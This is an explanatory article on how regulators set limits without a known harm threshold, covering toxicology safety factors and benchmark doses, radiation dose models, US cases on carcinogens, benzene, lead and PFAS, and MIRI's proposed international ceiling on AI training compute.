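# Setting regulatory limits without a known harm threshold: toxicology, radiation, climate and AI training compute

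## What it means to set a limit without a known threshold

A regulatory limit is a maximum that an authority places on some exposure or activity, such as the pesticide residue on a piece of fruit or the radiation a worker receives in a year. If regulators know the harm threshold, meaning the level of exposure below which a given harm does not occur, they can set the limit below it. Often nobody knows where the threshold lies, or whether there is one. Regulators still have to choose, because having no limit means permitting any level.

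Three fields have developed methods for setting a limit without knowing the threshold for harm. Toxicologists find a dose that does little or no visible harm to laboratory animals, then divide it to get a dose they expect people to tolerate for a lifetime. Radiation protection bodies assume that every dose adds some risk of cancer and cap the yearly dose at a level where they judge the risk tolerable. Climate negotiators agreed on a maximum warming, 2°C and later 1.5°C, and scientists calculate how much carbon dioxide the world can emit before reaching it. A newer proposal would put an international ceiling on the computation used to train an AI model, and its proponents don't know the threshold for harm either.

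### The shape of the dose-response curve

Each method depends on an assumption about the dose-response curve, which shows how the frequency or severity of a harm changes with the amount of exposure. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) points out in *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment* that the curve's shape depends on the substance, the test subject and the kind of harm, so a single chemical can have one curve for weight loss and another for death. Three shapes matter most when setting a limit.

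A dose-response curve with a threshold stays at zero up to a certain dose and then rises. EXTOXNET's *Dose-Response Assessment*, a university teaching page from 1997, illustrates this with an invented chemical. At 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the animals show no effect. At 1,000 they have liver damage, at 2,000 some also die or show developmental harm, and at 10,000 half of them die. The threshold for liver damage lies somewhere between 100 and 1,000, but it can't be placed more exactly because no animal received a dose in between. A regulator who keeps exposure well under 100 expects to prevent the harm altogether.

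Radiation regulators assume that the added risk of cancer is proportional to dose, so halving the dose halves the risk, and only a dose of zero eliminates it. This is called the linear no-threshold model. *A restatement of the natural science evidence base concerning the health effects* (McLean, Adlen and colleagues, 2017) estimates that if 100 people each receive 100 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological effect), about one of them will develop cancer because of it, while about 42 will develop cancer from other causes. On this assumption, the added risk at 1 mSv, the recommended yearly limit for members of the public, is about 1 in 10,000. If ten million people each received that dose, it would cause about 1,000 cancers under the linear model, but none if there were a harm threshold at 10 mSv.

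The same evidence at 100 mSv is therefore compatible with a thousand cancers or with none at the dose level the regulator controls. Some specialists object to multiplying a small individual risk by a large population. Vanmarcke (2016), in *Importance of Engaging in Dialogue with the Population after a Nuclear Accident*, calls the message this sends "simplistic and alarming", given how little anyone knows about risk at low doses. McLean and colleagues lean the other way and warn against dismissing a small individual risk when very large populations bear it.

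The remaining shape is a curve with a sudden jump. Harm stays low or climbs slowly up to some point, and then a small further increase causes a very large harm, as when an ice sheet passes the point beyond which its collapse continues by itself. This is technically a kind of threshold too, but mistakes are harder to correct. A regulator who overshoots an ordinary threshold by five percent will probably see a few mild cases and can then lower the limit, while the same overshoot past a jump may leave no chance to correct anything. Observations from below the jump don't help much in locating it, since a long record without accidents looks the same whether the jump is near or far.

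### Four reasons why a threshold may be unknown

The simplest reason a threshold may be unknown is that none exists. EPA treats some cancer-causing chemicals as having no threshold, so in theory every exposure to them carries a small but nonzero probability of cancer. EXTOXNET gives the usual biological argument that a single molecule can alter a cell's genes and so give that cell the potential to become cancerous. If this is right, further research will never find a threshold. The regulator has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which toxicology cannot determine.

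Alternatively, a threshold exists but the studies are too small to reveal it. The arithmetic here is simple and the result surprises many people. Suppose a laboratory gives a chemical to 50 animals and none of them develops a tumour. (Fifty is realistic: *Test No. 451*, the OECD's guideline for cancer studies in rodents, sets a minimum of 50 animals of each sex per dose group.) How high could the true tumour rate be? If each animal has a chance *p* of a tumour, the chance that all 50 escape is (1 − *p*)^50. Set that equal to 5%, the conventional cut-off for a result too unlikely to take seriously, and solve:

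(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

A dose that causes tumours in nearly 6% of animals would still produce no tumours in one experiment out of twenty. If the true rate were 1%, about 61% of experiments would produce no tumours.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a simple rule to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a single death. When an event has not happened in *n* cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. If none of 50 animals develops a tumour, that upper end is 6%. By the same rule, a laboratory would need about 300,000 animals, with no tumour in any of them, to rule out a risk of 1 in 100,000.

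Real experiments do somewhat worse, because animals also get tumours without the chemical, and the researcher has to compare the dosed group with an undosed one. Even if none of 50 undosed animals has a tumour, five of 50 dosed animals must have one before the difference is significant on a standard one-sided test at the 5% level. An experiment in which four dosed animals (8%) have tumours can therefore be reported as showing no significant effect.

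Toxicologists most often start from the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which a study found no harmful effect. In *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022) stress that a NOAEL is not necessarily a dose without effect. For harms that an animal either has or does not have, they put the average estimated effect at the NOAEL close to 10%. They also note that small or insensitive studies tend to produce higher NOAELs than powerful ones. Weaker studies therefore tend to make a chemical look safer, which creates an incentive to run them.

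Studies of people can be far larger and still be too small. Vanmarcke reports that detecting the extra cancers from 100 mSv would require two perfectly matched populations of 100,000. A few extra deaths are hard to detect because cancer is already so common. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its 2026 proposed rule *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, cites an estimate that 20% of Americans will die of solid cancers in any case. McLean and colleagues conclude that at sufficiently low doses, all the curve shapes they compare fit the available data, both with and without a threshold. Counting cases therefore cannot show whether a threshold exists. EPA instead considers how a chemical causes harm, and where that is unclear for a carcinogen, it typically assumes a straight-line relationship between dose and risk.

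Thresholds also differ between people and between places. EPA defines a population's threshold as the lowest threshold of any individual in it, so finding it requires finding the most sensitive person. A study of healthy adults or closely related rats won't do that. Variation also makes a threshold harder to see in population data. If a thousand people have thresholds scattered between 1 and 100 units of a substance, each person's response is flat up to their threshold and then rises, but the curve for the whole group climbs gradually from 1 unit and looks as though there were almost no threshold. Toxicologists allow for such differences with part of their customary 100-fold safety factor. Setting a single limit for a global hazard also means choosing whose threshold counts, because a rise in sea level that a rich city can manage with dikes will flood an atoll.

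Finally, people may disagree about what harm is. EPA's definition of the NOAEL allows some effects at that dose if assessors do not consider them adverse. For example, a table of EPA values from the 1980s, reproduced by EXTOXNET, bases the reference dose for fluoride (the daily intake that EPA expects to carry no appreciable risk over a lifetime) on "objectionable dental fluorosis", a discolouring of the teeth. The table lists this effect as cosmetic, and someone who does not count stained teeth as harm would use the same data to set a higher threshold. More and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may reach different decisions about a NOAEL because it involves expert judgement. Larger studies would narrow some of these disagreements, but they could not settle whether stained teeth count as harm.

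### Limits, targets and triggers

The right number also depends on what happens when someone exceeds it. A binding limit prohibits anyone from exceeding it. For example, international recommendations for planned activities cap the added radiation dose at 1 mSv a year for the public and 20 mSv for radiation workers, and most countries have written those figures into law (the United States allows workers 50 mSv). A policy target, such as holding global warming to 2°C, is an outcome governments agree to aim for. No single factory or country can cross it, and it restrains nobody until governments turn it into limits on particular emitters. A trigger is a level above which someone must report an activity or an authority must examine it more closely, but the activity may continue.

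These differences matter a good deal under uncertainty, because a wrong guess has different consequences in each case. A binding limit that is too low forbids harmless things, while a trigger that is too low mostly wastes paperwork and inspectors' time, so a regulator with the same evidence can reasonably set a trigger much lower. A trigger also gives the regulator information, which is scarce when the harm threshold is unknown.

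A single scheme can use both a binding limit and a trigger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, has drafted an example of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The draft, described in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, bans training runs above one level of computation. From a level a hundred times lower, it requires developers to declare their runs, obtain approval and accept monitoring. MIRI calls both levels "thresholds", which invites confusion. The upper one is a binding limit, while the lower one is a trigger, though a strict one because developers need permission in advance. Neither is a harm threshold, because no one has found that danger begins at either level.

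### Training compute in the place of dose

The AI models at issue consist of very large sets of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust repeatedly while processing data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measure the amount of work, not its speed. For language models, a common approximation is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, processed in training. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations. MIRI calculates that sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, would need 730 days to perform that many.

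A compute ceiling prohibits training runs above a stated number of FLOP. MIRI would prefer to restrict dangerous capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and MIRI fears that by then it might be too late. Developers can estimate the compute before they start, so compute takes the place of dose, and the model's capacity to cause catastrophe takes the place of response. MIRI concedes that the link between the two is loose.

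MIRI says "nobody knows" how high a ceiling is too high, and all four of the reasons above seem to apply.

There may be no threshold if danger grows gradually with every increase in compute. MIRI's view is closer to a jump in danger. It compares the situation to that of a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead, has almost no idea how far away it is, and ought to brake.

There is little evidence for where a harm threshold in training compute would lie, if one exists. Researchers have measured how a model's prediction error falls as training compute grows, but prediction error is hard to translate into real-world ability, and the measured relationship holds only while algorithms and data quality stay fixed. A record without catastrophes is also less reassuring here than in the laboratory, because a compute ceiling concerns models trained with more compute than those in the record. By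 the 3/*n* rule, three hundred models without a catastrophe would put the risk at no more than about 1% per model, but only for further models like those three hundred.

The harm threshold also differs between developers, because better data and algorithms yield a more capable model from the same number of FLOP.

People also disagree about which harm the ceiling should prevent. MIRI notes that someone worried about job losses might want it low enough that no new model ever surpasses the existing ones. MIRI is mainly concerned with superintelligence and hopes that the unacceptable level is higher than today's best models. But because it cannot tell how much higher, it recommends staying below those models.

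## Safety factors in toxicology

EXTOXNET's invented chemical can illustrate how toxicologists calculate a limit. It harmed no animals at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight but damaged livers at 1,000. Suppose the animals ate it every day for two years, and a company now wants to put it in food.

The assessor collects the available studies and looks for the harm that appears at the lowest dose, since a limit low enough to prevent that harm should prevent the others too. The study that shows this harm becomes the critical study. For example, the critical study might show liver damage in animals, with a no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) of 100 milligrams per kilogram per day. The assessor divides this by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The resulting limit is 1 milligram per kilogram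 per day, or 60 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. Toxicologists now call the divisors uncertainty factors, while older texts call them safety factors.

Food regulators call the result an acceptable daily intake, and EPA calls it a reference dose. In 1962 the World Health Organization (WHO) defined the acceptable daily intake as a daily dose that, over an entire lifetime, "appears to be without appreciable risk" on the facts known at the time (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013, *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*). No regulator has attached a binding number to "appreciable", and much of the argument about safety factors stems from that. The method also assumes a harm threshold, so regulators generally treat cancer-causing chemicals differently.

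### A real case

Results for real chemicals are less clear-cut. The US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, which assesses chemicals at hazardous waste sites, publishes "minimal risk levels" calculated in much the same way. Pohl and Abadin (1995), in *Utilizing Uncertainty Factors in Minimal Risk Levels Derivation*, describe how the agency's panel handled carbon tetrachloride, a solvent. Rats that received 5 milligrams per kilogram a day for ten days developed small cavities in their liver cells. Blood tests showed no liver damage at that dose, but at higher doses liver cells died.

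The panel therefore had a dose with an effect and no NOAEL. By default the agency divides such a dose by 10 to estimate where a NOAEL might have been. Because the cavities were a mild change, the panel divided by 3 instead, then applied the two usual tens:

5 ÷ (3 × 10 × 10) ≈ 0.017

The panel rounded this to 0.02 milligrams per kilogram per day, for exposures of up to 14 days. If the panel had considered the cavities more serious, it would have divided by 1,000 and set a limit of 0.005, less than a third as high, from the same experiment.

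Such departures are common. In 1993 and 1994 the panel derived 113 minimal risk levels and departed from the default factors of 10 in 30 cases. Assessors with good or bad data can end up far from the default of 100. For zinc, which people need in their diet, the panel had a study of women taking supplements and divided by only 3. For HMX, an explosive, it divided by 1,000.

### Where the 100 came from

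Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a 100-fold safety factor in their 1954 article "100-Fold Margin of Safety". According to Martin and colleagues, the number was arbitrary. Lehman and Fitzhugh expected it to cover the differences between animals and people, and between sensitive people and healthy laboratory animals. They also wanted some protection in case the many foreign substances in food made one another more harmful.

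In 1980 a historian asked Fitzhugh and some retired colleagues how they had picked a safety factor of 100, and whether they had ever considered 80 or 500 (FDA, *Oral History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, 1980). Fitzhugh remembered comparing doses that had proved safe in animals with doses that had poisoned people, but said he no longer remembered the details. Bert Vos thought 100 had seemed so excessive that nobody could be wrong by more than that. Geoffrey Woodard suggested that "we maybe got the figure first" and justified it afterwards, and Fitzhugh agreed that this was probably part of the explanation.

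Woodard also recalled a colleague's list of about 300 chemicals, with lethal doses for animals and some corresponding figure for humans. The average difference was about tenfold, and multiplying by another round 10 gave 100. He said that by 1980 toxicologists treated the number like scripture. The men were recalling events from a quarter of a century earlier, and their accounts don't fit together perfectly. None of them described a calculation that could have produced a different number, such as 70.

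An international committee of food-additive experts, convened by WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, adopted a safety factor of 100 in 1957 "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". Its reasons included that a few dozen test animals have to represent a whole population, that many people are already ill, and that nobody knows exactly how much of an additive people eat. The committee did not say how much of the factor each reason accounted for.

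The safety factor of 100 was interpreted as 10 × 10 only after it had been chosen. Crump (1984), in *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes*, attributes this interpretation to a 1972 paper by Weil and suspects that the original choice had something to do with humans having ten fingers. Dourson and Stara (1983), in *Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors*, looked for evidence for each factor of ten and concluded that biological data supported both the use and the size of the factors.

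One of their tests used 490 experiments that had measured lethal doses in rats. For 92% of the chemicals, dividing the dose that kills half the rats by 10 was enough to reach a dose that kills about one in 750. This gives mild support to the second factor of 10, but laboratory rats resemble one another much more than people do, and food regulators are usually trying to prevent harms other than death.

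Once the 100-fold safety factor was split into a factor of ten for differences between species and a factor of ten for differences among people, it no longer included an allowance for mixtures. In 1981 the equivalent international committee on pesticides decided that possible interactions between residues did not require a change in how it set limits. It reasoned that the possible combinations were endless and the data scarce, and did not claim that the 100-fold factor already covered interactions.

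### Splitting the tens

In 1993 the toxicologist A. G. Renwick proposed dividing each ten again. One part covers kinetics, meaning how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a chemical. The other covers dynamics, meaning how strongly the tissues react to whatever reaches them. The WHO's International Programme on Chemical Safety adopted a modified version the following year:

animal to human: 4.0 (kinetics) × 2.5 (dynamics) = 10

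among people: 3.16 (kinetics) × 3.16 (dynamics) ≈ 10

If researchers measure one of the four quantities for a particular chemical, the assessor can replace its default with the measured value and keep the other three defaults. For example, if experiments show that people end up with twice the internal dose that rats do, the assessor replaces 4.0 with 2, and the overall factor falls from 100 to 50.

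The overall factor can also rise to protect people who inherit a slow version of CYP2D6, a liver enzyme that breaks down many drugs. Martin and colleagues cite an estimate that protecting 99% of them could take a factor of 52 for kinetics alone. Replacing 3.16 with 52 brings the overall factor to about 1,600.

The default values rested on little evidence. Renwick first chose 4 for differences in kinetics among people, after looking at one sweetener and six drugs in healthy adults. For five of the seven, the standard deviation was at most 80% of the mean. If the values follow a bell curve, 99% of people then fall below 1 + 2.33 × 0.8 ≈ 2.9 times the mean, and he rounded up to 4 because the studies were small. He conceded that the data would support a factor of 10 for animal-to-human kinetics alone, but he wanted the factors to multiply to 100 so that nobody would have to re-evaluate every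 chemical already assessed. The value 3.16 is the square root of 10.

### Dividing again when the data are poor

Regulators add further factors when there is less evidence on a chemical than in the standard case. A common reason is that the animals were not dosed for long enough, since harm that takes a lifetime to develop may not show up in three months. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* gives the usual lengths as 14 days for a very short study, 90 days for a short one and about two years for a chronic one. Martin and colleagues compared eight sets of guidance and found that agencies' default factors for getting from a 90-day result to a lifetime limit range from 2 to 10.

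Another factor, typically between 3 and 10, applies when even the lowest tested dose did harm, as with carbon tetrachloride. If a kind of study is missing, such as one on reproduction, a further factor of 1 to 100 can apply. A chemical with only a 90-day study and no NOAEL might therefore have a divisor of 10,000. Its limit would rise if someone paid for a better experiment, which is one of the system's advantages.

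Agencies don't agree on the basic factors either. Most of the eight sets of guidance use a factor of 10 for differences among people, but the industry body ECETOC proposes 5 and one set of German guidance proposes 25.

### Why a NOAEL rewards small studies

Critics mostly object to dividing the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) by a safety factor, but the NOAEL itself is also a problem because weak studies tend to produce high ones. Two hypothetical experiments show why.

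Suppose a laboratory gives ten animals 100 milligrams per kilogram a day, and two develop liver damage, while none of ten undosed animals does. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the laboratory may report 100 as the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). A second laboratory runs the same test with 50 animals in each group, and ten of the dosed animals develop damage but none of the undosed ones do. The rate is again 20%, but a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. The second laboratory therefore reports 100 as a harmful dose, and the NOAEL must be lower, so the larger study leads to a stricter limit.

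Crump makes the same point with fat in rats' livers. The average is 15.1 grams without the chemical and 18.4 grams with it, with a standard deviation of 10 grams. With 100 rats in each group, the difference is about 2.3 times its standard error, which is statistically significant. With 25 rats in each group, it is only about 1.2 times the standard error, and the laboratory could report no effect. Crump called this a "topsy-turvy state of affairs". It forces agencies to prescribe minimum sample sizes, which many laboratories then treat as the target.

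He also objected that a NOAEL has to be one of the doses tested, so it depends on how far apart the doses were, and that it ignores the slope of the dose-response curve. He imagined a company whose two-year study finds weight loss at every dose, probably because the chemical makes the food taste bad. The agency rules that it can't calculate a limit without a no-effect level. The company gets its limit only after spending another two years testing lower doses, even though the new results fall on the curve that the first study had already shown.

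### The benchmark dose

Crump proposed using the results for all doses. The toxicologist first chooses a small but measurable increase in the harm, such as 10%, then fits a curve to the results and reads off the dose that produces that increase. Crump called the lower confidence limit for this dose the benchmark dose. Martin and colleagues use the newer abbreviation BMDL, with the L for "lower". The BMDL replaces the NOAEL as the point of departure, the dose that the regulator divides by safety factors.

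The two made-up experiments show what changes. In one of the simplest curves Crump considers, with no threshold and no harm in undosed animals, the probability of damage at dose *d* is

*P*(*d*) = 1 − e^(−*qd*)

where *q* sets the steepness. Both laboratories saw 20% damage at a dose of 100, so both get the same best estimate:

*q* = −ln(0.8) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.0022

dose for 10% damage = −ln(0.9) ÷ 0.0022 ≈ 47

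The lower limit comes from the steepest curve that is consistent with the data. With 50 animals, the true rate of damage at a dose of 100 could plausibly be as high as 30%, which puts the 95% lower limit for the 10% dose at about 29. With ten animals, the true rate could be as high as 45%, and the lower limit falls to about 18. Dividing by 100 gives a daily limit of 0.29 milligrams per kilogram from the large study and 0.18 from the small one. The NOAEL from the small study would have given a limit of 1.

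Many harms also occur without the chemical, so Crump offers a measure called extra risk:

[*P*(*d*) − *P*(0)] ÷ [1 − *P*(0)]

Extra risk is the chance that the dose harms an animal that would otherwise have been unharmed. If half of undosed animals develop a lesion, an extra risk of 10% means the rate rises from 50% to 55%.

A starting point at which one animal in ten suffers harm is not obviously worse than the NOAEL it replaces, since the average effect at a NOAEL is about as large, and Martin and colleagues report cases as high as 25%. Crump also had a statistical reason for staying in that region, because different curves give similar answers where there are observations. If he had asked for the dose that harms one animal in 100,000, the answer would have depended mostly on which curve he chose. However, a regulator still has to get from a 10% effect in rats to a negligible one in people,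 and does so with the same factor of 100 as before.

### Is 100 too much or too little?

The argument against 100 is that it multiplies two cautious factors, which makes it excessive. Pohl and Abadin point out that if each factor of 10 covers 95% of cases, the product covers more than 95%. Suppose that a typical chemical needs no allowance for differences between rats and people or among people, and that for 95% of chemicals, a factor of 10 is enough for each. If the two needs vary independently and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a combined factor of 26 already covers 95% of chemicals, and 100 covers 99%, because few chemicals need a large allowance for both. Further factors for a short study and a missing NOAEL could put a limit far below any dose likely to do harm. Such strict limits have a cost, and Crump complained that the method gives regulators no way to compare it with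 the protection gained.

This argument is sound if each ten really covers 95% of chemicals. Martin and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence, deny that it does, and their objection begins with body size. Small animals burn energy faster for their weight and often clear chemicals faster. Metabolic rate rises roughly with weight to the power of 0.75, so the expected difference in tolerated dose per kilogram between a 70-kilogram person and a 250-gram rat is

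(70 ÷ 0.25)^0.25 ≈ 4

Scaling for body size gives a factor of about 7 between mice and humans. This takes up most of the tenfold safety factor for differences between species, before any allowance for the particular chemical. The starting factor for a typical chemical is therefore well above the 1 used in the compounding argument.

Direct comparisons support this, with reservations. For 61 cancer drugs, researchers compared the dose that killed a tenth of the animals with the highest dose that patients could tolerate. The two doses differed by more than a factor of 10 for 19% of the drugs in rats and 37% in mice, but only 3% in dogs. Cancer drugs are an unusual sample because doctors usually inject them and give them to very ill patients. These patients may be more sensitive than healthy people, which would exaggerate the gap. But the highest dose patients can tolerate still harms some of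 them, so a harmless dose would be lower.

The factor of ten for differences among people is harder to judge, because one must first decide how many people it may leave unprotected. In 2002, Hattis, Baird and Goble proposed a standard they called a "straw man", which requires 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 people suffer even a minimal effect at the reference dose. Hattis and colleagues had also assembled measurements of how much people differ in their handling of drugs and other chemicals, which they used to estimate how many people would still respond to one-tenth of a dose that affects 5%. The estimate was at most about 8 in 100,000 for half of the chemicals, and at most 2 in 1,000 for 95% of them.

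Both figures exceed the standard of 1 in 100,000. Under the bell-shaped curve that such estimates assume, reducing 8 in 100,000 to that level takes a factor of about 17 instead of 10, and reducing 2 in 1,000 takes a factor of about 130. The second factor of ten is therefore slightly too small at worst for most chemicals, but far too small for the few to which people react very differently.

These measurements come mostly from healthy adults, but newborns break down many drugs more slowly. In a study of 44 drugs, about a quarter of full-term babies in their first week and 70% of premature babies took more than 3.2 times as long as the average adult to clear half the dose. No children between two months and 18 years old did. Children as a group are thus not systematically more sensitive, but the default factor of 3.2 for kinetics is too small for many of the youngest.

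Several researchers have replaced the two factors of 10, one for differences between species and one for differences among people, with probability distributions, and calculated how often the combined factor exceeds 100. Martin and colleagues did this with data that Schneider and colleagues had used in 2005, which combined results for 63 cancer drugs tested in people and five animal species with the Hattis measurements of human variation. When the starting point is a rat study, a typical chemical needs a total factor of about 15, and covering 95% of chemicals would take about 330. The default of 100 is too small for 15 to 20% of chemicals, depending on how one adjusts for body size, and for more if the study used mice.

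Other analyses estimate that a factor of 100 is too small for anywhere from under 5% to nearly 40% of chemicals. The choice of data explains much of the spread. Hasegawa and colleagues (2010), who obtained one of the most favourable results, estimated variation among people from the difference between young and newborn rats, for just 18 industrial chemicals. Measurements on people seem the better guide, even though the people were mostly healthy and the chemicals mostly drugs.

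A safety factor of 100 is several times larger than necessary for the typical chemical but too small for a substantial minority. A regulator looking at a new chemical can't tell which kind it is. A factor that is too small doesn't necessarily make many people ill, because the critical effect is often mild and many people take in less than the limit.

The same calculations could replace the fixed factor as well as test it. In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council described a reference dose defined by a stated risk, for example 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. With such a dose, a regulator could estimate the risk that remains at the limit and the added risk of exceeding it, which Crump found missing. But the dose would look more exact than it is, because no experiment can observe a risk of 1 in 100,000, and Martin and colleagues cite work showing that the choice of probability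 distribution alone can change the conclusion.

Martin and colleagues are more worried about mixtures. If 100 chemicals act independently and each, at its own limit, affects 1 person in 10,000, together they affect nearly 1 in 100. Chemicals with similar effects can add up to a harmful dose even when each is below its own threshold. The European Commission's scientific committees had argued that cautious limits for single substances make harm from such combinations unlikely, but Martin and colleagues reply that the limits are not cautious enough. They suggest an extra factor or a wider margin for every chemical until better data arrive. They also want the defaults to represent a reasonable worst case, to give a company that believes its product is safer than average a reason to pay for a study that proves it.

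## Chemicals treated as having no safe dose

Dividing by 100 doesn't give a safe dose for a chemical that adds a little cancer risk at every dose. A hundredth of the dose that gave rats no visible tumours carries less risk, but still some, and the division doesn't show how much. US authorities have banned such chemicals, accepted a small stated risk, acted only on significant risks, or cut exposure as far as equipment and budgets allow.

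### Prohibition

In 1958 Congress required companies to show that food additives were safe before selling them. The law's Delaney clause barred the FDA from treating an additive as safe at any dose if it caused cancer in people or animals. Nobody could then estimate the risk from a tiny dose, and in practice the ban applied only to amounts that chemists could detect.

But chemists became much better at detecting residues. Farmers used to fatten cattle with diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that causes cancer. In 1962 Congress allowed such drugs as long as an approved test found no residue in the meat. About ten years later, researchers gave cattle radioactively labelled DES and found traces in the livers that the approved test had missed, so FDA moved to ban it, even though the meat was no more dangerous than before. Even at one part per trillion, a gram of food contains about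 three billion molecules of a medium-sized chemical, so a rule that allows no detectable residue gets stricter as instruments improve.

The FDA tried to exempt trivial risks from the Delaney Clause. In 1986 it approved two cosmetic dyes that had caused cancer in animals, after estimating the lifetime risk to users at no more than 1 in 9 million for one and 1 in 19 billion for the other. The next year, in *Public Citizen v. Young*, a federal appeals court accepted that the risks were trivial but overturned the approvals because the clause's wording allowed no exception. Another court applied the same reasoning to pesticide residues in processed food in 1992, and four years later Congress removed pesticides from the clause.

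The clause still covers additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of the food dye Red No. 3 because it causes tumours in male rats, though the agency said the mechanism that causes them does not occur in people.

### One in a million

The alternative to a limit of zero is to choose a risk small enough to ignore and calculate the dose that produces it. Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the US National Cancer Institute proposed this in *Safety Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961) and suggested treating a risk of 1 in 100 million as "virtually safe".

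Their method starts from the highest tumour rate that is consistent with the experiment, which for no tumours in 50 animals is 8.8% at the 99% confidence they asked for. They then followed a bell-shaped curve downwards and assumed that each tenfold cut in dose lowers the response by one standard deviation, which they considered cautiously slow. A rate of 8.8% lies 1.35 standard deviations below the middle of the curve and 1 in 100 million lies 5.61 below it, so the divisor is

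10^(5.61 − 1.35) ≈ 18,000

In 1973 FDA proposed the same risk level, 1 in 100 million, for drugs like DES. A test for residues would be good enough if it could detect the amount that carried that risk, so "no residue" would no longer depend on the latest instrument. In the final rule of 1977, FDA changed the figure to 1 in 1 million because it had decided that the stricter level imposed burdens without much benefit to health. It later replaced the curve with a straight line to zero.

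Changing the curve affected the divisor more than changing the risk level did. In the example, raising the risk level from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 million reduces the divisor from 18,000 to about 2,500. Replacing the curve with a straight line then raises it to 88,000.

Regulators now usually draw the line from a benchmark dose. In the larger of the two invented experiments on liver damage, the lower confidence limit for the dose that harms 10% of animals was 29 milligrams per kilogram per day. If the harm had been cancer, the calculation would be

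slope = 0.10 ÷ 29 ≈ 0.0034 per milligram per kilogram per day

dose at 1 in 1 million = 0.000001 ÷ 0.0034 ≈ 0.00029 milligrams per kilogram per day

This amounts to dividing by 100,000, which gives a limit a thousand times lower than the usual factor of 100 would give. EPA would also adjust for body size. If all 340 million Americans took in this dose throughout their lives, the line predicts 340 extra cancers in total, or four to five a year.

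EPA adopted the one-in-a-million risk level widely but not uniformly. Since 1990 it has accepted risks between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000 when cleaning up hazardous waste sites. Kathryn Kelly, who traced the history of the number in 1991, concluded that it was essentially arbitrary and that FDA had meant it as a level at which a risk is practically zero. A higher risk, such as two in a million, isn't necessarily unacceptable, though people often use the number as if it were the limit of acceptable risk.

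### Significant risk and the benzene case

Benzene, a solvent and a component of petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1. OSHA reasoned that nobody had shown any level to be safe, so the law required the lowest level industry could achieve. It had not estimated how many deaths the cut would prevent.

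The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 by five votes to four, with no majority opinion. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the five, argued that a workplace can be safe without being risk-free, and that OSHA had to show that the existing limit left workers with a significant risk and that a lower one would reduce it. For example, he wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from chlorinated water could not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour significant.

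Stevens allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions and did not require scientific certainty. Justice Marshall, dissenting, objected that the decision placed the burden of medical uncertainty on workers. The agency may be unable to act against a risk that researchers cannot yet measure, however serious it turns out to be.

OSHA then estimated that 45 years of workplace exposure at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, against about 10 at 1 ppm. In 1987 it again set the limit at 1 ppm. Requiring proof delayed the limit by nine years but did not change it. The remaining risk was still ten times the level Stevens had called significant, because OSHA judged that industry could not achieve a lower limit.

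### A goal of zero and an enforceable limit

Under US drinking-water law, the EPA first sets a health goal at a level where it expects no harm, without considering cost. It then sets an enforceable limit as close to that goal as is feasible.

EPA's goal for lead in drinking water is zero, since nobody has found a level that is harmless to children's developing brains. But lead mostly enters the water from pipes and fittings after it has left the treatment plant, so EPA uses a trigger for action instead of a maximum. Since 1991, a utility has had to act if more than a tenth of the taps it samples exceed 15 parts per billion. In 2024, EPA decided to lower the trigger to 10 parts per billion, starting in late 2027.

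PFAS are long-lasting synthetic chemicals used in products such as non-stick coatings and firefighting foam. In 2024 EPA set a goal of zero in drinking water for two of them, PFOA and PFOS, because it considers them likely to cause cancer in people. It set the enforceable limit for each at 4.0 parts per trillion, the lowest concentration that laboratories nationwide could reliably measure. Better instruments could justify a lower limit, as under the Delaney clause, but here EPA must also consider whether utilities can afford to meet it.

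The 2024 rule also set limits of 10 parts per trillion for three other PFAS, and a combined limit for mixtures of those three with a fourth. To apply the combined limit, a utility divides each chemical's concentration by a level that EPA considers safe for that chemical and adds the results. The total must not exceed 1. Water with 6 parts per trillion each of PFHxS and PFNA meets both individual limits but fails the combined one, because 6/10 + 6/10 = 1.2. The combined limit addresses the problem Martin and colleagues raised about chemicals that are each below their own limit.

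In May 2026 EPA proposed to keep the 4.0 limits but let utilities ask for two more years, until 2031, to meet them. Utilities need time to build and test treatment equipment and to find the money, according to EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026). EPA also proposed to drop the requirements for the other four chemicals. Its reason, according to National Law Review's *EPA Advances New PFAS Actions*, is that the 2024 procedure was unlawful, not that the chemicals have been found to be safer.

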